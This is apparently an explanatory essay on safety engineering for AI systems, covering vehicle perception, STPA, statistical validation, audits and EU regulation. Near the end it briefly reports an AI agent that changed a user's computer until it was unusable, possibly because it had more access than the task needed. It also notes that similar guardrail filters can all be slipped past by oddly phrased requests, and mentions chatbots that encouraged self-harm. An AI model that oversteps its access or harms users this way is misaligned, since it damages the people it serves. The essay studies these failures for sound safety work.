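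The specification limits SMIRK to rural roads and requires it to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian could easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for a pedestrian who isn't there can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* lists several rationales that ISO 21448 permits for acceptance criteria. A new system might have to be at least as safe as the one it replaces, prevent more harm than it causes, or be shown to add little to people's ordinary risk of death. Its makers might also have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. These rationales can conflict. A robotaxi that saves many passengers but endangers road workers could prevent more harm than it causes, yet fail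 the requirement to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable because its makers could still do more for the workers at reasonable cost.

The SMIRK team set numerical limits for the neural network, which is easier than setting a limit on deaths. For example, the network was allowed to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and to produce at most one false detection per thousand images within 80 metres. In testing, it produced about two false detections per thousand images, partly because it mistook simple shapes for people.

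The team's remedy was a "safety cage", a second network that rejects detections that look unlike the training data. This cut false detections to 0.15 per thousand images, but it also rejected real people, which raised the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. That was still within the limit, but the overall rate does not show how unevenly the additional misses were distributed. Of the 2,762, 2,546 were of men and only 13 were of women.

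Another requirement was that, in 99% of sequences of five images, the network miss a pedestrian at most once. With the safety cage, it missed a pedestrian at least twice in 2.3% of sequences. This exceeds the 1% that the requirement allows, but Borg and colleagues count it as a pass because they apply a limit of 3% in their results.

The team then tested the whole system. Six scenario features, such as the pedestrian's speed and starting point, gave 2,430 combinations. The team chose 25 that together were meant to cover every pair of values. SMIRK braked as early as it could in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK also ignored all 13 simple objects, such as cones and cubes, that crossed its path.

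Testing every pair of conditions is efficient, but it can miss a trigger that needs three conditions at once, such as a child running diagonally towards a fast car. The simulated world also contained only what the team had added, so SMIRK never had to distinguish a pedestrian from a statue or a coat on a fence. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their negative examples, and that more realistic radar signals might have changed the results.

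The project produced a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It followed AMLAS, a University of York method that prescribes 34 pieces of evidence. That is a lot of work for a brake that operates only on simulated country roads, and SMIRK never reached the last step, monitoring in use. But because the team published everything, an outsider can find the uneven misses and the inconsistent limit.

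### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can start before there is anything to test, when a system is only a sketch. It treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be software, a person or an organisation, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps, which the Mars Polar Lander can illustrate.

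1. List the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. For the lander, the loss is the spacecraft and the hazard is descending too fast near the surface.
2. Draw the control structure. The lander's computer commands the descent engines, and sensors in the legs send it feedback. The computer also has a process model, which is its record of the state of the thing it controls, such as "in the air" or "on the ground".
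3. Look for unsafe control actions. For each command, ask when it would be hazardous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Shutting down the engines is hazardous while the lander is in the air.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, and write requirements that prevent it.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the fourth step for the lander:

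| Part of the control loop | On the lander |
|---|---|
| Controlled process | The legs vibrate as they unfold |
| Feedback | The computer receives a touchdown signal in the air |
| Process model | The computer records the lander as on the ground |
| Unsafe control action | The computer shuts down the engines |
| Loss | The lander crashes |

An analyst works through this table from the bottom up. After noting that an early shutdown would be disastrous, the analyst asks what could make the computer record a landing that has not happened. The answer leads to the missing requirement that the computer ignore the leg sensors until the lander is close to the ground.

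### Why a list of failures misses this

In an older method, failure modes and effects analysis, engineers start by listing the ways each part can fail, then work out what would follow. For the lander, they would have considered a broken leg sensor or a computer crash, but would have had no reason to consider a sensor that correctly detects movement and a program that correctly responds to it.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives other examples. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the device, and nobody could drive the cars off at the other end. In another example, a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front in a planned test. An antenna was in the way, so the software switched, as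 designed, to a missile in a better position, which was live.

In both cases, an analyst would have had a fair chance of finding the problem by asking when a command would be dangerous, but almost no chance by asking what would happen if a part broke.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparative evaluations, STPA found every cause that older methods found and many more, and cost much less. They developed and teach the method, and their handbook deliberately omits references, so readers cannot check the comparisons there. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls STPA labour-intensive and says that it needs experts. Google has tried STPA on the reliability of its services, but Thomas co-wrote the published account, so this evidence also comes partly from the method's developers. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers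 worked part-time on Google's analysis for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for the effort if the judgement is right, although preventable incidents are easier to recognise in hindsight.

### STPA and machine learning

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three machine-learning systems: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a system that learns how much insulin to give a patient, and text-to-image tools. They found that the steps carried over but needed adapting, because the systems differ in opacity, autonomy and the complexity of their outputs. The method also drew attention to social causes of harm and connected each harm to someone who could reduce it. The study had no comparison group using another method, so it shows that STPA can be used on such systems but not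 that it works better than the alternatives.

The sepsis model illustrates what the method adds. A data scientist would normally measure how many cases the model misses. An STPA analyst would also treat the doctor as a controller and ask when the doctor might fail to order tests. For example, the model might give no warning, and the doctor might take the lack of a warning as reassurance. We can't determine how often that happens from the model's error rate alone.

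*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed earlier work and found that most studies analysed only how a system operates after its release. But collecting data and training a model also involve commands and feedback, and a mistake during development can cause an insufficiency later. The paper proposes an extended method, DeepSTPA, and demonstrates it on systems that include a learned emergency brake.

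STPA is limited with neural networks because a control diagram doesn't show which inputs a network will get wrong. Engineers can use STPA to establish that missing a stationary trailer is dangerous and to decide what to test, but they have to run the tests to find out which trailers the network will miss.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a carmaker wants to show that its cars cause fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a little below the recent US average. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the probability of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). When *r* equals 3/*n*, this probability is about 5%. After *n* miles without a death, the carmaker can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*:

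n ≈ 3 / (1 per 100 million miles) = 300 million miles

A good car can easily fail this test. If its true death rate were half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 300 million miles without a death. After one death, the carmaker would need about 474 million miles in total to support the same claim.

The calculation also assumes that nothing relevant changes. Strictly speaking, each software release restarts the count of miles. A fleet that drives 3 million miles a week would need almost two years on one release to reach the total, and no company would leave known problems unfixed for that long. Engineers can argue that a small update leaves most of the old evidence valid, but they have to show that it does. Waymo's school-bus problem, for example, arose when a new prediction method changed the effect of an existing feature.

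The environment changes too. Miles driven in dry weather are weak evidence of how a vehicle will perform in snow, and Hanselaar and colleagues note that traffic in five or ten years may differ from the traffic that engineers designed for. Events are also not always independent; Waymo's closed-lane incidents, for example, came in clusters.

Putze and colleagues accept that nobody can feasibly validate a self-driving car by mileage alone. A method in an annex to ISO 21448 reduces the distance by counting hazardous behaviour instead of harm. Suppose the limit is one injury per 100 million miles, and one in 1,000 cases of phantom braking injures someone. The tolerable rate of phantom braking is then one per 100,000 miles, which takes 300,000 miles without phantom braking to demonstrate. If phantom braking may cause only a tenth of the permitted injuries, because other behaviours cause injuries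 too, the distance rises to 3 million miles.

This is a much more practical test, but the figure of one in 1,000 needs its own evidence. If the true figure is one in 100, the carmaker has driven a tenth of the necessary distance. Putze and colleagues also note that the standard does not require anyone to quantify risk.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers learn little about Area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) from miles driven without incident, because each trigger there is rare. Hanselaar and colleagues describe a "heavy tail" of unusual situations that each add little risk but together make up a significant part of daily driving. Engineers can estimate how much of the tail they have yet to see from the number of kinds of trigger they have seen exactly once.

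Suppose a fleet logs 1,000 encounters with triggering conditions, and 40 kinds of condition appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is:

chance that the next encounter is a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / encounters = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

The same reasoning applies to the birthdays that appear once in a language model's training text. The 4% is a share of encounters, not of miles, and does not measure how dangerous the new kinds of encounter will be.

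The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and that conditions stay the same. When the fleet expands to a new city or the software changes, the old log may no longer represent what the cars will encounter. Clustering is a subtler problem. If seven cars meet the same unusual road closure on one day, the log shows seven encounters with a kind of event that should count as seen once, and the estimate comes out too low. Engineers can reduce this error by counting each closure once.

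The result also depends on what counts as a "kind". Someone who sorts lane closures by the layout of the cones will find more new kinds than someone who groups all closures together. Engineers should choose the categories before they count, and make them fine enough that one remedy works for the whole category. The log can include only triggers that somebody noticed, so it misses any insufficiency that has never produced a visible error.

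A related method, called capture–recapture, estimates how many problems reviewers have overlooked. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems in a specification, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's problems, so we can guess that the 15 are also half of the total, which would be 30. Together the reviewers found 25, so about five remain. The SMIRK team used a technique of this type after reviewers had inspected its documents separately. If both reviewers tend to overlook the same things, the true number will be higher than the estimate.

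### Four remedies

Once engineers have found an insufficiency, they can improve the system, restrict where it runs, hand control to a person or design against foreseeable misuse.

Improving the system is the only one of these that removes the insufficiency while keeping the whole service. Developers must know the cause to do this, and the change can create a new problem, as SMIRK's safety cage did for men. Some limits have no technical fix yet.

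Restriction is faster and can work even when the cause is unknown, so Waymo stopped driving on freeways while its engineers looked for the cause. But a car that enforces its own limits has to recognise them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* analyses a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on divided highways with clear lane markings. If its perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the system invites the driver to let go when someone needs to steer. The paper's engineers had given this function no safety integrity level because the driver remains responsible, yet they found that it could cause serious injury. They proposed that the car use different sensing methods to confirm where it is.

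Handing control to a person works best when there is plenty of time. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver who needs eight seconds to look up and understand the road will travel 240 metres before responding. The car therefore has to detect early that it needs to hand over, which is hardest when the cause is an insufficiency nobody knows about. A remote assistant has more time when the car is stationary, but can still give a wrong answer, as the one in Austin did.

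Designing against misuse means assuming that people will behave as they usually do. Dobbe reports that, after the fatal Tesla crash in Florida, investigators found that the car's design had allowed the driver to disengage for long periods and to use Autopilot in ways that contradicted Tesla's guidance. Software that won't start on unsuitable roads prevents misuse better than such guidance can. Warnings are still worth giving, but they should be the last resort because they only work if the person already likely to misuse the system follows them.

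For a serious hazard, engineers will usually need more than one of these measures. A sensible order is to restrict the system first, then improve it, and lift the restriction when tests show the improvement works. Relying on a person is reasonable only if engineers have tested what real people do.

### The Safety Shell

All four remedies work best against known insufficiencies. To deal with unknown ones, a car can compare several driving systems while it drives and act when they disagree. A common arrangement pairs a main system with a simpler monitor that triggers emergency braking if it detects danger. This prevents some crashes but ends the trip, and stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is itself dangerous.

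Hanselaar and colleagues propose a different arrangement, the Safety Shell, which has two or more channels. Each channel is a complete driving system with its own view of the road and its own planner. Software called an arbiter checks each channel's planned path against every channel's view. The arbiter normally uses the preferred channel, switches to another safe one if danger is approaching, and applies emergency braking only if no channel has a safe plan in time.

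In one simulation, the preferred channel showed a pedestrian well away from the road, while the second channel showed the same person about to step onto it. According to the second channel, the car had 1.6 seconds left before it would have to brake hard. The arbiter waited a tenth of a second, in case the preferred channel corrected itself, and then switched to the second. The car continued safely.

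Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with other designs at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h. These are the results when one or two channels failed to detect an object throughout the test:

| Design | One channel misses it: collided | One channel misses it: completed trip | Two channels miss it: collided | Two channels miss it: completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single system | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
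| Main system and braking monitor | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Three views, one planner | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The Safety Shell also handled false detections better. When its second channel detected a pedestrian who was not there, the car braked at only 0.2 metres per second squared on average, while the design with a braking monitor braked at 8, close to the hardest a car can brake.

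The benefit of a third channel may be smaller in practice than the table suggests, because the third channel always detected the object in these tests. Real channels may share blind spots, and Hanselaar and colleagues say they know of no method for measuring how different two channels are. They also tested only ten types of scenario in simulation. The results support the arbiter's logic, particularly its ability to keep the car moving, but a carmaker would need data on how often channels fail together to estimate how many crashes the arbiter would prevent.

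### Newer standards for AI

ISO 21448 applies to whole vehicle functions and gives little guidance on building a neural network. ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, addresses this gap for road vehicles. It covers both wrong outputs from AI components and faults in them. It also gives guidance on steps that ordinary software development does not have, such as specifying and checking a dataset, and on monitoring a model after release. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* describes it as a complement to the older standards, for use whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model.

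Outside the car industry, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The report provides information but sets no requirements. A more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in preparation in October 2025 (Chambers, 2025, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*).

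Chambers, who has worked on safety-critical systems for 50 years, thinks such standards are fruitless for self-driving cars because nobody fully understands how the neural networks work. Chambers thinks it is best to remove AI from functions that need the highest integrity. That is good advice where a simpler device can do the job, and a conventional monitor can sometimes limit what an AI component is able to do. But no conventional program recognises pedestrians well enough to replace a neural network, so removing the network would mean giving up pedestrian recognition.

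### What carries over to other software

The idea of a triggering condition and most of the loop also apply to AI systems other than vehicles. Schnitzer and colleagues, at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, propose a version for AI in general called AI Hazard Management. They use "AI hazards" to mean root causes of harm, such as biased training data, whereas ISO uses "hazard" to mean a potential source of harm. Developers go through a list of these causes while they build the system and record evidence that they have reduced each one to a tolerable level.

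The framework classifies each cause by when it arises, what type of method can deal with it, and whether it lies in the AI system or in the wider application. Overfitting, where a model adapts too closely to its training data, is technical, and developers can measure it. Dealing with discrimination also requires a judgement about social values. A poor choice of model is procedural, and the remedy may be to make developers write down their reasons for it. Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate the framework on an AI system for power grids. The list of causes came from that project and mainly covers neural networks, so developers of a chatbot would have to extend it.

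Identifying hazards carries over best, because STPA lets analysts choose which losses matter. Dobbe uses the same approach to examine the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities used a risk-classification system to help select whom to investigate and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. In Dobbe's analysis, the authorities had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family and no adequate safeguard against one. If they had listed "a family loses its home because of a wrong accusation" as a loss, they would have found it hard to overlook the need for an effective appeal.

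Acceptance criteria and statistics carry over less well to general-purpose models. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that traditional safety engineering assesses a product in the setting where people use it. A humanoid robot needs a gentle grip in a care home, but in a factory the most important requirement may be that maintenance staff can switch it off. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know which of these uses the model will have.

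The 3/*n* rule still applies to an assistant. After 300,000 test conversations without a dangerous answer, a developer can claim a rate below one in 100,000, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day could still give up to 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The claim holds only if the test conversations resemble the real ones.

Each of the four remedies has a counterpart in software. A developer can retrain a model, block it from certain subjects or users, refer a distressed person to a human counsellor, or show users which answers are doubtful. Adding several filters resembles adding channels to a car. McDermid and colleagues suggest assessing such guardrails for common-mode failure, the engineering term for several safeguards failing in the same way at the same time. If a developer builds two filters from the same language model, an unusually phrased request may get past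 both.

Online services are easier to monitor than cars in one respect, because every conversation or ranked feed already passes through the company's computers. But a crash is usually obvious, while a person who follows bad medical advice may never tell the company what happened. Developers therefore have to look for harm, for example by asking a sample of users later what they did with an answer, which requires the users' consent.

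## Auditing the intended function

Developers can use these methods on their own systems, but outsiders have to trust the results unless an independent auditor checks them. Many audits would still pass a system with a functional insufficiency, because the auditor checks the system against its specification, which contains the hazard. An auditor who checked Waymo's cars against their ranking of duties in September 2025 would probably have found that they followed it, even though some of them were driving past stopped school buses.

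### What hiring audits leave out

Audits of hiring software have a similar gap. Raji and colleagues observe that these audits focus on the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline under which each protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The audits rarely mention whether anyone has validated the product, for example by checking that applicants with high scores do better at the job.

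Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the software picks 20% of them at random. About 200 men and 200 women get interviews, so the ratio of women to men selected is about 1 and the software passes. Another tool predicts performance accurately but selects 200 men and 150 women, so it fails with a ratio of 0.75. The low ratio is a good reason to investigate the second tool, but neither ratio measures whether the software works.

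Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly "bias audit", in which an independent auditor compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The law does not require evidence that the scores predict anything about the job.

Evidence on whether a hiring system's scores predict job performance is harder to get than selection rates. An employer observes the work only of the people it hired, who mostly had high scores. The best test would be to hire some applicants regardless of score and compare their scores with their later performance, but few employers will want to do this.

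An auditor also has to decide what counts as working. Raji and colleagues consider three definitions and find each incomplete. Fitness for the intended use doesn't help if that use is impossible, such as detecting criminality from a face. A system can live up to the seller's claims without solving the buyer's problem. Meeting the expectations of everyone affected is too broad a standard because it includes every ethical concern about AI. An audit of the function can combine the three definitions by starting from the seller's claims and checking whether a system that fulfils them would prevent a stated list of losses.

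### Auditing a health assistant

A company might advertise an AI assistant to the public as a way to find out whether a symptom needs a doctor. An audit of the assistant's function could follow six steps adapted from the engineering loop for cars. The figures below are invented unless they come from a named study.

The auditor first reconstructs what the company built the assistant to do. The evidence includes the written requirements, the rewards used in training, the tests a new version must pass before release, and everything customers see, from advertisements to terms of service. Suppose the company trains the assistant on users' ratings and approves releases based on medical exam questions. Neither measures whether people make better decisions about seeing a doctor, so the assistant fails the audit because its makers never specified the function they sell. It also fails if the company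 will not produce the documents.

A company could try to pass the audit by promising less, such as by labeling the assistant "for information only", so the auditor should also read a sample of conversations, with personal details removed. If many users ask whether a symptom is urgent, the audit should cover advice on urgency regardless of the disclaimer.

The auditor next lists the possible losses by comparing the company's hazard analysis with what patients, carers and emergency doctors say could go wrong. A user might stay at home with a brain haemorrhage or stop taking a prescribed medicine. The assistant can also harm people who never used it, such as a baby whose parent asks about a fever, or patients who wait longer in an emergency department because the assistant sends too many healthy people there. The list has to include unnecessary referrals as well as missed emergencies, because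 an assistant that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency. The assistant fails this step if outsiders readily name a serious loss that the company's analysis omits, or if nobody at the company is responsible for preventing a serious loss.

To search for triggering conditions, an auditor needs permission to run the assistant many times, changing one thing at a time. Suppose doctors write 200 scenarios in which the right advice is to seek urgent care, and the assistant gives that advice in 194 (97%) when the first message contains every symptom. When the first message leaves out the decisive symptom, which a simulated user reveals only if asked, the assistant gives the right advice in 130 (65%).

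The company may not have noticed this. If 90% of its test cases contain every symptom, its average is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 65% = 93.8%. If half of real users leave something out, the average in actual use is 81%. This is realistic, since participants in Bean and colleagues' medical trial often began with an incomplete description. The auditor should also vary the language, the length of the conversation and whether the user suggests a wrong diagnosis. The assistant fails if its performance drops below the required level under any common condition, even if its average is high enough.

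Tests with simulated users cannot show what people do with the answer, so the auditor also has to run a randomised trial in which some people use the assistant and others use whatever they normally would. The assistant fails if its users choose the right kind of care no more often than the control group. The three models in Bean and colleagues' trial would have failed this test.

The smaller the benefit a company claims, the larger and more expensive the trial needed to test it. If 44% of people choose correctly without the assistant and the company claims that 50% will with it, a trial needs about 1,080 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the company claims 60%, about 150 per group are enough. A company should not advertise a small benefit if it cannot afford a trial large enough to demonstrate it.

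Once the assistant is in use, the auditor compares what happens with what the company predicted, using complaints, flagged conversations and a later survey of users who agreed to take part. Suppose the company predicted at most one dangerous answer per 100,000 conversations, and a follow-up of 50,000 conversations finds four. At the predicted rate, the expected number is 0.5, and the chance of finding four or more is about 0.2%. The prediction was almost certainly too optimistic, so the assistant fails. A single incident of a kind that nobody foresaw counts as a failure only if the company doesn't update its hazard list.

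Finally, the auditor judges the residual risk against a criterion set before the tests. The company must produce the dated criterion, the reasons for it and the name of whoever approved it. Suppose the criterion requires the assistant to recommend urgent care in at least 90% of emergencies under every common condition, and to send at most 15% of people with minor illnesses to an emergency department. The company's average of 93.8% for emergencies is above the 90% threshold, but the assistant fails because it reaches only 65% in the incomplete conversations. It would also fail if the company had no criterion, or had relaxed it after seeing the results.

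A pass applies only to the version the auditor tested. When the company retrains the assistant, someone has to repeat at least the search for triggering conditions, and also the trial if the new version talks to users differently.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest among current laws to requiring an examination of a system's intended function. It applies in full to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, their operators must assess and then reduce the "systemic risks" that stem from the design or functioning of the service, including its algorithms. These risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. An operator therefore cannot answer a complaint by showing that its feed works as designed.

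The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has applied them to the design of feeds. In February 2026 it preliminarily found TikTok in breach over its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender system (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also found that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parental controls required time and skill from parents.

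The Commission's investigation of TikTok resembles several steps of the health-assistant audit. The Commission examined TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, consulted experts, and considered both whether safeguards exist and how people respond to them. It concluded that TikTok needs to change the basic design of its service. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. A fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if turnover reached the $186 billion ByteDance reportedly hoped for in 2025.

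In July 2026 the Commission issued similar preliminary findings about autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*).

In November, a second set of findings against TikTok concerned the ranking itself. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more content like it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. In the engineers' terms, this would be an insufficiency of specification, because the ranking does not distinguish interest from distress. The triggering condition is a user who keeps watching such videos because they are struggling.

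Officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged the engagement-based recommender of a major platform. They also said TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but had neither analysed them properly nor set appropriate safeguards. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

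All these findings are preliminary. TikTok has the right to inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*. The same investigation has settled one issue, advertising transparency, on which TikTok made binding commitments in December 2025. In a separate case in 2024, TikTok agreed within months to end a scheme in the EU that gave users points for watching videos. But the Commission opened its case on the main feed in February 2024 and took two years to reach its first findings on design, during which the recommender could have changed many times.

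The Act also requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the Act, including the duty to assess risks. To do this, the auditor might examine the function itself, or might only confirm that a risk assessment exists and covers the required headings. TikTok has had to commission these audits since 2024. If the Commission's findings are right, either the auditors overlooked the shortcomings or their reports did not lead TikTok to correct them.

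### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two terms that closely match the car engineers' terms. A system's "intended purpose" is the use that its provider intends, as described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The provider of a "high-risk" system, such as hiring software, has to evaluate the risks of both kinds of use, test the system against metrics defined in advance and judge the remaining risk acceptable.

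Since advertising helps to define the intended purpose, a company that sells a symptom checker would find it hard to rely on a disclaimer in its terms of service. The Act is weaker where a company makes no medical claim, because whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its intended purpose. The maker of a general assistant may never have stated a medical one. Yet *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have come to use general assistants as health tools by default. If that use does not make the assistant high-risk, its maker has no duty under these provisions to consider foreseeable misuse. The Act has separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, but these concern "systemic" risks and were not written for cases where one person gets bad medical advice.

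The high-risk duties have no enforcement record yet. The Act originally set most of them to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, providers assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The monitoring rules don't specify how to analyse the data. California's reporting law, and New York's from 2027,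 apply only to a few developers of the most advanced models and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control.

### What companies tell investors

US securities law produces one of the few public records of AI risk, because companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these disclosures cover the harm that AI does. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and found 1,901 for which a company involved had filed reports before and after the incident. They checked whether the filings mentioned the type of risk that had materialised.

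| Group of incidents | Number | Share with a disclosed risk type |
|---|---|---|
| System failures: false information, security weaknesses, lack of capability or robustness | 796 | 67% |
| Social system harms: damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation and surveillance, concentration of power | 169 | 2% |
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% |

"System failure" is broader than "fault" here because it includes a chatbot's false answer even if the software has no defect. Many social system harms can occur while the software works as its owner wants. In one incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose that type of risk in its filings before or after the incident.

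Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that can cost them money. Someone who suffers discrimination can sue, but damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim. This explanation fits the results, although they observed disclosures, not costs. The size of the gap depends partly on how finely they divided the risks. With seven broad categories of risk instead of 24 narrow ones, the share of social system harms with no matching disclosure fell from 98% to 58%, still well above the 33% for system failures.

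The matching was also lenient. In a sample, almost half the matches were based on a general sentence about the company's AI, such as Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed". AI models did most of the coding, although the main model agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents.

An auditor should therefore not take the list of losses from the company's own account of its risks. In the study's safety category, the relevant passages for 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents named only the company itself as a victim, through lawsuits, fines or damage to its reputation. Companies also disclose over-reliance unevenly. Tesla warns investors about over-reliance on driver assistance, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely omit the risks of relying on their chatbots.

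### What an incident record would need

Incident databases could help show how often functional insufficiencies cause harm. Allmendinger and colleagues used the AI Act's terms to label each incident as use within the intended purpose or as misuse. Their paper gives no totals for this label, but their released dataset includes it. Their classification by type of risk is a rougher guide, and puts 43% of all 9,001 incidents under malicious actors and misuse. Among the 1,901 matched incidents, the share is 8%, partly because reports of malicious use often name no company.

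Totals for the label would not settle the question either. Under the coding instructions, harm from a system's errors, bias and design all counts as "within purpose", so a programming error and a badly chosen objective get the same label. Coders are also told not to judge whether a misuse was foreseeable. An over-trusting user, whom designers are expected to plan for under ISO 21448, can therefore be grouped with a fraudster.

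In December 2018, a machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. According to the database entry, the machine did this "accidentally", but the entry lacks the detail needed to distinguish between three possible causes. If a worn gripper squeezed too hard, the cause was a fault. If the machine applied its normal force and nobody had specified how it should handle pressurised cans, the cause was an insufficiency of specification. If it was supposed to recognise such cans but its camera could not distinguish them from other items, the cause was a performance insufficiency.

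To tell them apart, a record would need at least the following:

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The requirements in force at the time | Whether the behaviour departed from the specification |
| The exact version, settings and recent changes | Whether investigators can reproduce the behaviour |
| The inputs, outputs and actions in order | Which step went wrong |
| The conditions of use, including what the user knew | The triggering condition and any foreseeable misuse |
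| The number of similar uses without harm | How often the condition leads to harm |
| The remedy, and whether the behaviour came back | Whether the diagnosis was right |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) makes a similar proposal for AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Developers would keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and would give investigators access on request. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with access to a user's computer changed the system so much that the computer became unusable. The cause might have been a misunderstood request, more access than the task needed or an error in the code connecting the agent to the machine. Public databases rarely contain the logs needed to distinguish these causes, because their entries are voluntary and come mostly from published reports.

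The record also has to cover more than the AI system. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes how a plausible but wrong output can pass through review, publication and a final decision, each of which works as intended. Someone who records only the output will look for the remedy in the model, when changing the review may be cheaper. Popchanovska and colleagues add that companies sometimes respond to an incident with denial, which delays the information regulators and courts need.

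Even a long list of incidents is weak evidence of danger if the number of similar uses is unknown. Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 entries represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 conversations, because a single entry can describe many users. An increase in entries can also come from wider use or more press attention. News-based databases also under-represent slow, diffuse harm.

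Companies will not volunteer such detail if it exposes them to fines. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries. It finds that learning from accidents and holding companies to account often require opposite designs, and suggests a separate system for each. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. For a health assistant, emergency doctors would be an obvious group to include, because they may treat people the assistant told to stay at home.

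In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend compulsory reporting for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reporting for the rest. That would spare small developers most of the work, but it would miss diffuse harms that are never severe in any one case. A regulator would have to use surveys or experiments to look for them.

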